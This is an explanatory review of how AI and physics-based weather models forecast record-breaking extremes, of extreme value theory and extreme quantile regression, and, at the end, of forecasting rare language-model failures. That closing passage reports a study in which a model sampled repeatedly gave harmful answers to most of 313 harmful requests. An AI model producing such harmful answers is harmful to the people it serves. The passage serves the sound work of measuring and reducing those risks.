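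The main AI models in the test were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which each predict a single value for every place and time. The physics-based model was HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all cases in 2020, the three AI models predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes). GraphCast and FuXi also predicted temperature better at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

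The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an outcome broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and they predicted too few records of each kind. HRES's error for cold records hardly changed with the margin, and HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation and behave as if their forecasts for each location had a soft cap near its most extreme training value. The version of GraphCast used for 2020 was also trained on 2018 and 2019 data, so some of the 2020 records may not have exceeded its training data, which should have made them easier to forecast.

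### The forecaster's dilemma

A score that counts only record-breaking days ignores false alarms on other days, so a forecaster who predicts a record every day will do well. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues addressed it in three ways. They reported errors on all days as well as on record days. They also compared precision (the share of predicted records that happened) with recall (the share of actual records that a model predicted), and HRES had higher precision than the AI models at the same recall. Finally, they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, and HRES still did better in cases where both it and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record.

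These checks make it unlikely that HRES did better merely by predicting extremes too often. But they don't show that a cap on the AI models' forecasts caused their growing errors. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a perfect forecast of the average is too low, on average, for outcomes selected for being high, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the old record is 40 °C. The best forecast under squared error is 38 °C. On days that turn out above 40, 42 and 44 °C, it is too low by an average of about 3.1, 4.7 and 6.6 degrees. The error grows almost linearly with the margin above the old record, although nothing limits the forecast. Real data mix many forecast situations, so the argument shows only that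 selection can produce this pattern.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, add that the AI models and HRES are not directly comparable, because the AI models estimate an average over possible futures, while HRES simulates just one and so isn't pulled towards the average. This difference cannot fully explain why HRES had smaller errors. Simulations drawn at random from the distribution in the example would also average 38 °C on the record days, and their scatter would make their squared error larger than that of a forecast of the average. HRES must therefore have had better information about the records, or a more favourable standard of comparison.

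The choice of reference data explains much of the result for temperature. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues mainly measured the AI models' errors against ERA5 and HRES's errors against its own starting fields, the HRES analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test on a coarser grid and measured every model against both datasets. The table gives the models' root-mean-square errors in two-day forecasts of the 2020 records found in ERA5, in degrees for heat and metres per second for wind.

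| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

The ranking for heat reverses when the reference changes, but HRES is best for wind under both references. Zhang and colleagues also compared operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES, using the HRES analysis as the reference. HRES again did better, even though GraphCast's fine-tuning data included the test year. The evidence that AI models really do worse is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature. Even for wind, the result depends on which cases are selected. When HRES and an AI model both predicted a wind record, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5.

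### Forecasts that give probabilities

A forecast of the average can stay below the old record even when a new record is fairly likely. Newer AI models avoid this problem by producing an ensemble, a set of different possible futures whose spread represents the uncertainty. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on records set in 2022. Their main score for heat and wind looks only at the part of the forecast beyond the old record u:

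∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome x was at most z and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. If no record occurs, any probability the forecast gave to a record adds to the score. If a record occurs, the score rises when the forecast gave too little probability to values that high. The calculation includes every day, so it avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

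Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' scores were 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's for heat and 34 to 41 per cent better for cold. For wind, three were better and one was clearly worse. Raising the threshold to two standard deviations of local variability beyond the old record increased the advantage for heat to between 55 and 62 per cent. But only 28 cases in the year were that hot, and the physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so fewer false alarms account for most of the improvement. On those 28 cases, the error of FGN, which Google distributes as WeatherNext 2, was 18 per cent larger than the physics-based ensemble's. The results for cold are better evidence of skill on actual records, because all four AI ensembles had better (lower) scores on the 203 cases that passed the same threshold for cold, and FGN's score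 was roughly half the physics-based ensemble's.

Wessel and colleagues measured how often a heat record in 2022 exceeded every member of a forecast ensemble. Against the HRES analysis, this happened for 39 to 45 per cent of records with the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for FGN and 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast, both AI ensembles. Against weather stations, the shares were 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble and 50 to 52 per cent for the AI ensembles, a narrower gap. The study defined records relative to 1979–2017, but Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the FGN version used for the 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021, so some of these records may have been within its training range.

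Zhang and colleagues had expected AI ensembles to have similar difficulties because they learn from the same historical data. For temperature, the 2022 results are evidence against a general failure beyond local records. Messori and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion, based almost entirely on tests of single-value models.

### Events that are new to one place

A temperature that would be a record in London may be ordinary in Baghdad, and a global model is trained on data from both. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two ways a model can predict an event that is unprecedented in one place. Extrapolation relies on weaker events at the same location. Translocation applies what the model learned from equally strong or stronger events elsewhere that developed in a similar way.

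In 2025, some of the same researchers tested this on tropical cyclones by training versions of FourCastNet, an AI model, from scratch on edited data. The version trained without any cyclones of categories 3 to 5 failed to extrapolate from weaker storms and could not forecast category 5 storms. When the researchers removed such cyclones from only the Atlantic or only the Pacific, the model could still forecast category 5 storms in that ocean by transferring what it had learned from the other.

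In April 2024, 60 mm of rain fell on Dubai in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 kilometres wide. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm. At the same lead time, FuXi predicted the timing and location but less than 33 mm of rain, although its forecast one day ahead reached 44 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well. The training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain.

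To test whether GraphCast had relied on those storms, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it on altered data in which similar storms outside Dubai never produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. Its forecast for Dubai then fell to just over 30 mm, while its forecast of the wind and pressure patterns remained good. The predicted amount therefore depended on storms elsewhere in the training data. The result is weaker evidence of what GraphCast would predict if it had never seen strong storms, because it learned from the altered data that such storms bring at most 30 mm. The cyclone experiment is better evidence on that question because it removed the strong storms instead of falsifying them.

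Sun and colleagues also examined the five heaviest rainfalls of this type between 2020 and 2023. Each brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, below the training maximum of 126 mm, but GraphCast's forecasts five days ahead peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. The researchers take this as further evidence against extrapolation, since the model forecast too little rain even within its training range. But these five cases were chosen because their rainfall was so heavy, so even a perfect forecast of the average outcome would have been too low. Part of the shortfall comes from smoothing, because the models reproduce large weather patterns better than small ones and heavy rain is often concentrated in small areas.

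A rainfall generator gives a partial counterexample. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) excluded from training the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. The generator still produced many storms in the excluded range when given the initial rainfall of each excluded storm and a setting for extreme storms. The counterexample is only partial because generating storms of that size is easier than predicting which real storm will reach it.

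### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it becomes

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. They turned the storm positions in each ensemble into a smooth map of probability density and scored the density at the storm's actual position. FGN scored better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that enough ensemble members reproduced, and GenCast did so on 78 per cent. FGN's lead in average log score means that it typically gave the actual position about 2.5 times as much density as the physics-based ensemble did.

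FGN also did best at placing the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure. For this comparison, Chalumeau and colleagues defined a strong wind relative to each model's own winds, so a model was not penalised if all its winds were too weak. However, FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the HRES analysis. Both AI models still reproduced the relation between wind and pressure, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88 in the analysis.

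The weak winds alone do not show that the AI models failed to extrapolate. The test included every cyclone that reached hurricane strength, so many were probably no stronger than storms in the training data. ERA5 also underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the models' winds stayed close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on the HRES analysis, so the models may be reproducing an error in their training targets.

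GraphCast can forecast values above the largest in its local training data. It exceeded that maximum by more than half in Dubai. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' data for 2020, its forecasts two days ahead crossed local monthly heat records 3,888 times, about half as often as ERA5 did. Low predictions are therefore better explained by several separate causes than by a fixed ceiling at the local training maximum. These causes are averaging over possible futures, smoothing of small features, weak training targets and, as the FourCastNet experiment shows, a lack of comparable strong events anywhere in the data.

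Location is easier to predict because it depends mainly on the large-scale flow of the atmosphere, which can resemble the training data even when the outcome is a record. In Dubai, the pressure pattern was well within the local training range, and only the rainfall and the northward transport of moisture were unprecedented. Messori and colleagues describe a similar case from December 2022, when a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than operational physics-based models, but not the sharpness of the temperature drop.

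Learned models can lose their advantage in predicting cyclone tracks when the track is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse on rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. How well learned models predict a cyclone's location therefore also depends on what their training data contain.

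### Remedies

One remedy is to add simulated extremes to the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest using climate models, which can produce many plausible events stronger than any on record. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, show how to search for such events directly. They ran a weather model from the conditions two days before Hurricane Fiona reached Canada in 2022, and repeatedly adjusted those conditions slightly to bring the simulated storm closer to a chosen outcome. After 1,000 rounds, the storm turned towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012, with a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size came close to this result.

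However, the model's grid was too coarse to resolve the core of a hurricane, and the method doesn't show how probable such a storm is. Developers would need that probability to decide how often such storms should appear in the training data, since a model trained on too many extreme storms may predict too many. Simulated events also extend the training range, but real events can still fall outside it. Messori and colleagues note that training on simulations of warmer climates remains largely untested as a way to improve forecasts of record-breaking events.

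Better training targets already improve AI forecasts of cyclone strength. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on both global weather analyses and a database of historical cyclones. On average, its forecasts of track, intensity and wind radius for cyclones from 2023 to 2025 were as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. It used far coarser inputs than regional models do. These results suggest that AI forecasts need not underestimate cyclone winds, although the test did not separate record-breaking storms from others.

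Messori and colleagues found some of the largest and most consistent gains in hybrid systems, which combine AI models with physics-based ones. Researchers improved a Canadian physics-based model by steering its large-scale flow towards GraphCast's forecast while the physics supplied the fine detail. Another group used Pangu-Weather's forecasts as boundary conditions for a regional physics-based model. For the July 2023 floods in North China, this produced useful forecasts of rainfall above 400 mm up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days before.

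Wessel and colleagues applied a simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, adjusting its mean and spread using its past errors. This reduced the share of heat records that exceeded every member's forecast from 39–45 per cent to 9–16 per cent, about the same as for the AI ensembles. But the corrected ensemble predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred.

Developers can also change the loss function. FGN minimises a score like the one above, but over all values instead of only those beyond a record, so it learns a distribution instead of an average. Such training may partly explain the good results of AI ensembles on temperature records, but these models also differ from older ones in design and training data, and no study has isolated the effect of the loss. Changing the loss can also improve one property at the expense of another. FourCastNet 3, whose loss also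 covers patterns at different spatial scales, underestimated peak cyclone winds less than GenCast did up to about six days ahead, but Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast predicted the weather around the cyclones better overall. In an earlier version of their study, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang and colleagues note that the usual losses target the mean or bulk of the distribution, and suggest adapting principles from extreme value theory.

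## Using extreme value theory to estimate beyond the largest observation

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample and with values larger than any in it. Statisticians use a two-parameter formula to describe everything above a high threshold, fit the parameters to the few largest outcomes, and calculate the probability of outcomes larger than any recorded. The formula comes from limit theorems that Engelke and colleagues liken to the central limit theorem, which says that averages of very different kinds of data approach a normal distribution.

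### Two limit theorems and one shape parameter

Choose a high threshold u and look only at the outcomes above it. For most well-known distributions, these outcomes approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess over u, and γ is the shape parameter. The approximation improves as u rises. When γ is 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ). When γ is negative, the tail ends at x = u − σ/γ, where the bracket reaches zero.

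Raising the threshold shows what γ measures. If the formula holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same γ and a new scale:

σ_v = σ + γ(v − u)

So γ is the amount by which the scale grows for each unit added to the threshold. Suppose σ is 20 for losses above 100. With γ = 0.2, the average excess over the threshold is 25 for a threshold of 100 and 50 for a threshold of 200. With γ = 0, it is 20 for both. With γ = −0.2, it falls from 16.7 for a threshold of 100 to 8.3 for a threshold of 150, and no loss can exceed 200. The normal distribution has γ = 0 and a uniform distribution has γ = −1. Student's t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, a bell curve with power-law tails, has γ = 1/ν.

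The other limit theorem concerns block maxima, such as the highest river level in each year. After a suitable shift and rescaling, the probability that the largest of n values is at most x approaches

exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ))

This is the generalized extreme value distribution, with the same γ as before. When γ = 0, it becomes the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−x)), which researchers have also used to forecast rare failures of language models.

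A short calculation connects the two theorems. If a single value exceeds x with a small probability p, then n independent values all stay below x with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). Substituting the generalized Pareto tail for p gives the extreme value distribution. For 1,000 exponential waits with a mean of one hour, np is 1,000·e^(−x), or e^(−(x − 6.9)), so the longest wait follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by 6.9 hours. An unshifted Gumbel has an average of 0.58, so the longest wait averages about seven and a half hours, the figure given in the first section.

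Block maxima suit records that contain only yearly peaks. If daily values exist, threshold methods usually make better use of them, because yearly maxima leave out the second-largest flood of a bad year, which can be larger than the worst flood of most other years.

### From a sample to an extreme quantile

The threshold method has four steps:

1. Sort the n outcomes and choose a number k that is small compared with n.
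2. Take the (k + 1)th largest outcome as the threshold u. Its quantile level is τ₀ = 1 − k/n.
3. Find the σ and γ that make the k excesses z most probable, by minimising the sum of ln σ + (1 + 1/γ)·ln(1 + γz/σ).
4. Calculate the quantile at the desired level τ from Q(τ) ≈ u + (σ/γ)·[((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^γ − 1].

Suppose the threshold is 100, which is the 95th percentile, the scale σ is 20, and we want to estimate the 99.99th percentile. Outcomes exceed the threshold 5 per cent of the time and the 99.99th percentile 0.01 per cent of the time, a ratio of 500. If the shape γ is 0.2, the estimate is 100 + 100·(500^0.2 − 1), or about 347. If γ is 0, a logarithm replaces the power, and the estimate is 100 + 20·ln 500, or about 224.

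| γ | Upper limit | 99th percentile | 99.99th percentile | 99.9999th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 200 | 128 | 171 | 189 |
| 0 | none | 132 | 224 | 316 |
| 0.2 | none | 138 | 347 | 871 |
| 0.4 | none | 145 | 651 | 3,839 |

The four tails almost agree at the 99th percentile, where a sample of 2,000 would still include about 20 larger outcomes. They differ by a factor of nearly four at the 99.99th percentile and by a factor of 20 at the 99.9999th.

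In the row for γ = 0.2, σ equals γu, so the tail is a pure power law and the formula simplifies to Q(τ) = u·((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^γ. Engelke and colleagues describe a family of methods that assume this form, which leaves only γ to estimate but cannot represent a tail with an upper limit.

A high quantile can be estimated by reading it straight from the sorted data or by fitting a generalized Pareto tail to the largest values. Pasche and Engelke (2022) compared the two methods in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, using 100 simulated samples of 1,000 values each. Above the 99.9 per cent level, the sorted-data estimates were on average much too low, because they cannot exceed the largest observation. A generalized Pareto tail fitted above the 90th percentile removed this bias, but the estimate from any single sample can still be far off.

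### How many values to keep

A small k puts the threshold high, where the formula is accurate, but leaves few values to fit. For large samples, the standard error of the estimated γ is about (1 + γ)/√k. If the example above came from 2,000 outcomes, k is 100 and the standard error at γ = 0.2 is 0.12. The range within two standard errors is −0.04 to 0.44, which includes most of the γ values in the table. Errors in σ partly cancel errors in γ, because a sample that makes one estimate too high tends to make the other too low. Even so, the estimate of 347 has a standard error of about 90.

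With k = 400 the standard error would halve, but the threshold would drop to the 80th percentile, where the formula fits less well. The lognormal distribution from the first section, whose logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, shows how large the error from a poor fit can be. Its γ is 0 in the limit, but at its 95th percentile its tail has the same height, slope and curvature as a generalized Pareto tail with γ ≈ 0.28. Extrapolating from there gives a 99.99th percentile of 48, when the true value is 41, and a 99.9999th percentile of 185, when the true value is 116. Raising the threshold reduces this error only slowly, since the matching γ is still 0.19 at the 99.99th percentile.

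For the normal distribution, the estimate is instead too low. The matching tail at the 95th percentile has γ ≈ −0.20, which implies that no value can lie more than 4.04 standard deviations above the mean, but one value in a million actually lies more than 4.75 above it.

Statisticians choose k by plotting the estimated γ against the threshold and looking for a region where it stays steady, because if the formula is correct above one threshold, γ is the same above every higher one. They cannot compare how well different thresholds fit because, as Pasche and Engelke point out, each threshold leaves a different set of excesses to fit. For the lognormal, however, γ changes so slowly with the threshold that the plot can look steady at the wrong value.

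### Infinite means

The average excess over the threshold is σ/(1 − γ), so it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. With σ = 20, it is 40 at γ = 0.5, 200 at γ = 0.9 and 2,000 at γ = 0.99. When γ is 1 or more, the average is infinite.

For example, suppose P(X > x) = 1/x for x above 1, which has γ = 1. If we cap every outcome at 1,000, the average is 7.9. With a cap of one million it is 14.8, and with a cap of one billion it is 21.7. Without a cap, the average of a growing sample never converges, because ever larger outcomes keep raising it.

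A predictor trained with squared error estimates the conditional mean, which is not finite here. Its training loss and output depend mostly on the few largest training examples. Quantiles are still finite, and in this example the median is 2 and the 99.99th percentile is 10,000. However, the average quantile loss can also be infinite. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (Leroux, Dombry and Sabourin, 2026) avoids this problem by subtracting the loss of always predicting zero. The difference stays bounded however large the outcome is, and the same quantile minimises its average.

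Every finite sample has a finite average, so an infinite mean has to be inferred from γ. This inference is weak because γ is estimated imprecisely. An estimate of 0.8 from 100 excesses has a standard error of about 0.18, so the data are compatible with both a mean excess of a few times σ and an infinite one.

### Letting the tail depend on the input

So far, one tail has described all cases. Extreme quantile regression gives each input x its own threshold, scale and shape:

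Q_x(τ) ≈ Q_x(τ₀) + (σ(x)/γ(x))·[((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^γ(x) − 1]

A learned model estimates the formula's three quantities by interpolating between training inputs, and the formula extrapolates beyond the largest training target. An ordinary quantile regression first estimates the threshold Q_x(τ₀), often set at the 80th percentile, where data are plentiful. A second model then estimates σ(x) and γ(x) from the amounts by which outcomes exceed that threshold.

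*Extremal Random Forests* (Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke, 2022) uses a forest for the second stage. For a new input x, the forest weights each training example by how often the two fall in the same region of a tree. The method then finds the σ and γ that best fit the weighted excesses. The trees group examples with similar distributions, because trees that group by averages would miss an input that doubles the spread of the outcomes without changing their average. Gnecco and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true σ(x) and γ(x) as data accumulate. The proof assumes that the threshold is known, that the excesses follow the generalized Pareto distribution exactly, and that every tail is a power law.

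*Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (2021) builds two series of small trees, one that corrects σ and one that corrects γ. A single huge outcome can produce a very large correction, so the algorithm limits each correction to 1 before scaling it down further. The trees for γ are shallower by default and have a lower learning rate, and the user can also keep γ constant.

Pasche and Engelke use a neural network that outputs γ and the product σ(1 + γ) instead of γ and σ, because errors in the first pair are nearly independent and training is more stable. The network also receives the estimated threshold as an extra input, which improved its predictions and those of the boosting method. Pasche and Engelke recommend smoothly restricting γ to between −0.5 and 0.7. A network with this limit can predict values far above its training range but cannot predict a tail with an infinite mean.

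### How the methods compare

Gnecco and colleagues tested the forest on simulated data, where the true quantiles are known. Each training set had 2,000 examples. Only one input affected the outcomes, doubling their spread when it was positive. The outcomes followed a t-distribution with γ = 0.25, so the true 99.95th percentile was 17.2 when that input was positive and 8.6 otherwise. On average, only one outcome per training set exceeded the 99.95th percentile for its input.

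All methods did about equally well at the 80th percentile, but their errors diverged at higher levels. Over 50 repetitions with ten inputs, the extremal forest and the boosting method had by far the smallest errors. Ordinary quantile forests extrapolated poorly, and a model with a single σ and γ did not capture the change in spread. An additive model, which sums a separate smooth curve for each input, worked well with very few inputs but got worse with more irrelevant ones. With 40 inputs and heavier tails (γ = 1/3), the gap between the methods narrowed because the problem became hard for all of them.

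Pasche and Engelke ran three simulations with ten inputs and more complicated relationships. Their network had the smallest error in each, and its lead grew with the quantile level, mainly because its predictions varied less. The additive model's typical errors at the 99.99th percentile were about 43, 115 and 150 in the three simulations, and the last is about as large as the largest true quantile. Every method used the true 80th percentile as its threshold, which is unknown in real data. The developers of the winning methods also ran the comparisons, so the results are better evidence for using extreme value theory at all than for choosing one learned model over another.

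The true quantiles of real data are unknown, so Gnecco and colleagues checked coverage, the share of outcomes that fall below the predicted quantile. They predicted the weekly wages of American men in the 1980 census from age, education, race and ten random numbers. They trained each model on about 3,250 men and tested it on about 29,000 others. The extremal forest and the boosting method stayed close to the correct coverage at higher quantile levels. The ordinary quantile forest was accurate at the 90th percentile, but its coverage soon worsened at higher levels. The estimated scale σ jumped at 15 to 16 years of education, around the end of an undergraduate degree, while the shape γ stayed between 0.22 and 0.24.

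Coverage is a weak test on its own, because predictions that are too high for some people and too low for others can still give the right total number of exceedances. It also becomes unreliable at the highest levels because the expected counts are so small. Among 29,000 men, only about 15 should exceed their predicted 99.95th percentile.

### A flood forecast for Bern

The flood record of the river Aare at Bern, Switzerland, shows why it can help to let the estimated tail depend on inputs. Pasche and Engelke used measurements from 1930 to 1958 to estimate the 100-year level, the daily flow that the river should exceed about once in 100 years. Block maxima and the threshold method gave nearly the same answer. Between 1958 and 2014 the river exceeded that level in four separate episodes, compared with an expected 0.6 or so. If the estimate had been right and the river unchanged, the chance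 of four or more would have been about 0.3 per cent. The Swiss environment office reports a break in the river's extremes in the 1990s but has found no clear cause. The original estimate may also have been too low, because 29 years of data leave a 100-year level uncertain.

The network trained on the same early years. It used the previous ten days of flow at Bern and at a station upstream, together with rainfall at six stations, to forecast the upper tail of the next day's flow distribution. On 21 August 2005, the day before the river passed the 100-year level in its largest recorded flood, the network forecast a chance of about 2.5 per cent that the river would pass that level the next day. This was 920 times the everyday chance of about 1 in 36,500.

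That is still a small probability, and how useful it is as a warning depends on how often the network predicts similar ones. Pasche and Engelke considered a rule that issues a warning whenever the predicted probability reaches 100 times its everyday level. The rule would have warned before all four floods in the test period, with about 74 warnings in total, or 1.3 a year. That rate is acceptable if an unnecessary warning does little harm. Across all test days, the river exceeded the network's predicted quantiles slightly more often than those quantiles implied.

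Pasche and Engelke call the network a competitive alternative to physical flood models, but they could not compare the two directly because the official forecasts from 2005 are not available. Those forecasts underestimated the flood, partly because the forecasters did not believe the extreme rainfall predictions they had received. The network did well despite the unexplained break because the change showed up in its inputs, and more water upstream and more rain still meant a higher river at Bern.

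### Inputs beyond the training range

Extreme quantile regression needs training examples near the input where it predicts. When the input itself is larger than any in the training data, the prediction has to depend on other assumptions.

Engression, Shen and Meinshausen's method from the first section, assumes that noise acts on the input, so that y = g(x + noise). Suppose g is increasing, the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, and the data stop at x = 10. The 95th percentile of the noise is about 1.6, so the 95th percentile of the outcomes at x = 10 is about g(11.6). That is also the median outcome at x = 11.6, where there are no data.

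One can check the assumption that the noise acts on the input by looking inside the training range, where the curve of 95th percentiles should be the median curve shifted 1.6 to the left. If the noise acts on the output, the curve shifts up instead, and treating this as a shift to the left gives the wrong g. The two shifts look the same only when g is a straight line, and then the choice does not matter. To learn g(13) in this example, the method would need outcomes at the edge of the training range with noise of about 3, which occurs roughly once in 740 cases. Engelke and colleagues add that the proof that g can be recovered covers only a single input variable.

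**Progression.** This method, due to Buriticá and Engelke, replaces each value of the input and the outcome by its position on a common scale, the Laplace distribution, whose two tails are exponential. An input so large that only a share p of cases exceed it gets the value x* = ln(1/(2p)), and outcomes get a value y* in the same way. In many cases, the median outcome for large inputs is then close to a straight line:

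median(y*) ≈ a·x* + b·(x*)^β, with a between −1 and 1 and β below 1

Suppose an input is so large that only 1 case in 10,000 exceeds it, and the outcomes have the tail from the worked example, with γ = 0.2. The input is 8.5 on the common scale. If a is 1 and b is 0, the median outcome is 347, a level that 1 in 10,000 of all outcomes exceeds. If a is 0.8 instead, y* is 6.8, which corresponds to an outcome of about 247, a level that 1 in 1,800 exceeds.

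After the rescaling, the method still has to extrapolate the tails of the two variables. With no noise, every increasing function, whether √x or x², becomes the line y* = x*, because the largest input always goes with the largest outcome. Only the tails then carry information about the function's shape, so an error in either γ directly causes an error in the prediction. Progression also fails if the relation changes beyond the data, for example if outcomes stop rising once a safety valve opens. Engelke and colleagues report that the method's relative error is under control only up to a limit that depends on the sample size. The version for several inputs assumes that their effects add up, so it cannot represent a danger that arises only when two inputs are large together.

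Direction-only classifiers assign a class to a large input vector using only its direction. They first rescale each component so that a value exceeded in 1 case in 1,000 becomes 1,000, then divide the vector by its length. The rescaled inputs (1,000, 500) and (10,000, 5,000) have the same direction, so they receive the same class, even if the training data contain nothing as large as the second. They train only on the k largest inputs, because in ordinary training these inputs are too few to affect the average loss much.

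Engelke and colleagues review a proof that, on large enough inputs, the best classifier that uses only an input's direction does almost as well as the best possible classifier. The proof assumes that, among very large inputs of each class, length follows a power law and becomes independent of direction, and that neither class becomes negligible compared with the other. The method fails if the class depends on size, as when two drugs in a fixed ratio are harmless at one dose and toxic at ten times that dose. Direction also provides little information when components are never extreme together, because nearly all large inputs then point along one axis or another.

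Leroux and colleagues extended the idea to predicting numbers and tested it on 31 river stations in the upper Danube basin. They predicted the median flow at one station when at least one of the others had an extreme flow. The target flow grows with the size of the flood, so direction alone cannot predict it. The model instead predicts the ratio of the target flow to the largest of the other flows, with both on the common scale, and then multiplies by that largest flow. The model was most accurate on the most extreme 1 per cent of test days when trained on the most extreme 5 to 10 per cent of training days. Those test days were therefore mostly above the training threshold, and including less extreme days in training still improved the fit.

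Two baseline models that used the full input failed on the largest flows, but they also standardised the flows differently, by mean and standard deviation, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from using direction. Leroux and colleagues treated daily measurements as independent, although neighbouring days often belong to the same flood. They also chose a target station where extremes tend to coincide with those elsewhere. Even there, the ratio appeared to drop to zero when certain nearby stations had relatively low flows. They acknowledge that their assumptions may not strictly hold.

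### Few data, an unstable γ and unseen mechanisms

All these methods learn only from the extreme part of the data. In *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression*, simulated samples of 2,000 examples with 40 inputs left 400 excesses for fitting σ and γ. Extreme quantile regression often uses a threshold as low as the 80th percentile because learning how a tail varies with the input takes many examples, and a flexible model can compensate for some of the error from a low threshold. In a simulated time series, Pasche and Engelke found that the 80th percentile gave the smallest error and that nearby levels did almost as well.

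With so few data, γ is the hardest quantity to estimate, and high quantiles depend on it most. Gnecco and colleagues warn that small changes in the forest's weights can change the estimated γ and make the predictions unstable. To limit this, they use large tree regions and add a penalty of λ(γ(x) − γ₀)², where γ₀ is the estimate for all cases together and λ sets the penalty's strength. Users of boosting often keep γ constant, and the best networks in the time-series test also had a constant γ.

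A shared γ gives steadier predictions but underestimates γ for the inputs with the heaviest tails. If γ is 0.4 for one rare kind of input and the penalty lowers its estimate to 0.15, the predicted 99.99th percentile falls from 651 to 305, using the threshold and scale from the worked example. Rare inputs also supply the fewest excesses, so their data can do little to offset the penalty.

More data would reduce these errors, but no fit can describe a mechanism that produced none of the losses in the sample. Suppose an automated system's routine losses follow the γ = 0 row of the table, but once in 100,000 tasks the system also destroys a database, costing more than 50,000. A log of 2,000 tasks has a 98 per cent chance of containing no such case. If it contains none, the fitted tail puts the probability of a loss above 50,000 at practically zero. Even the heaviest tail in the table, with γ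 = 0.4, underestimates that probability by a factor of about 6,000.

This does not contradict the limit theorems, which apply as the threshold rises towards the largest possible loss. For this system, the threshold would have to be above all the routine losses, and the log has no entries there. The diagnostic plots would look normal, because the routine losses do follow the fitted formula. Inputs help only if the new mechanism acts through them in a familiar way, as the unexplained change at Bern apparently did. For example, the Bern network had no input that would register a failing dam.

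## Forecasting language-model failures rarer than any test has shown

Before releasing a language model, a developer may test it on a thousand queries, and users may then send it millions. At 95 per cent confidence, a test of 1,000 queries with no failures is compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million queries. Extreme value theory can narrow this down only if the developer also measures how close each query came to causing a failure, because 1,000 identical passes have no tail to fit.

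### Elicitation probabilities

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer 9,999 times can get a harmful one the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. This probability is often small but not zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

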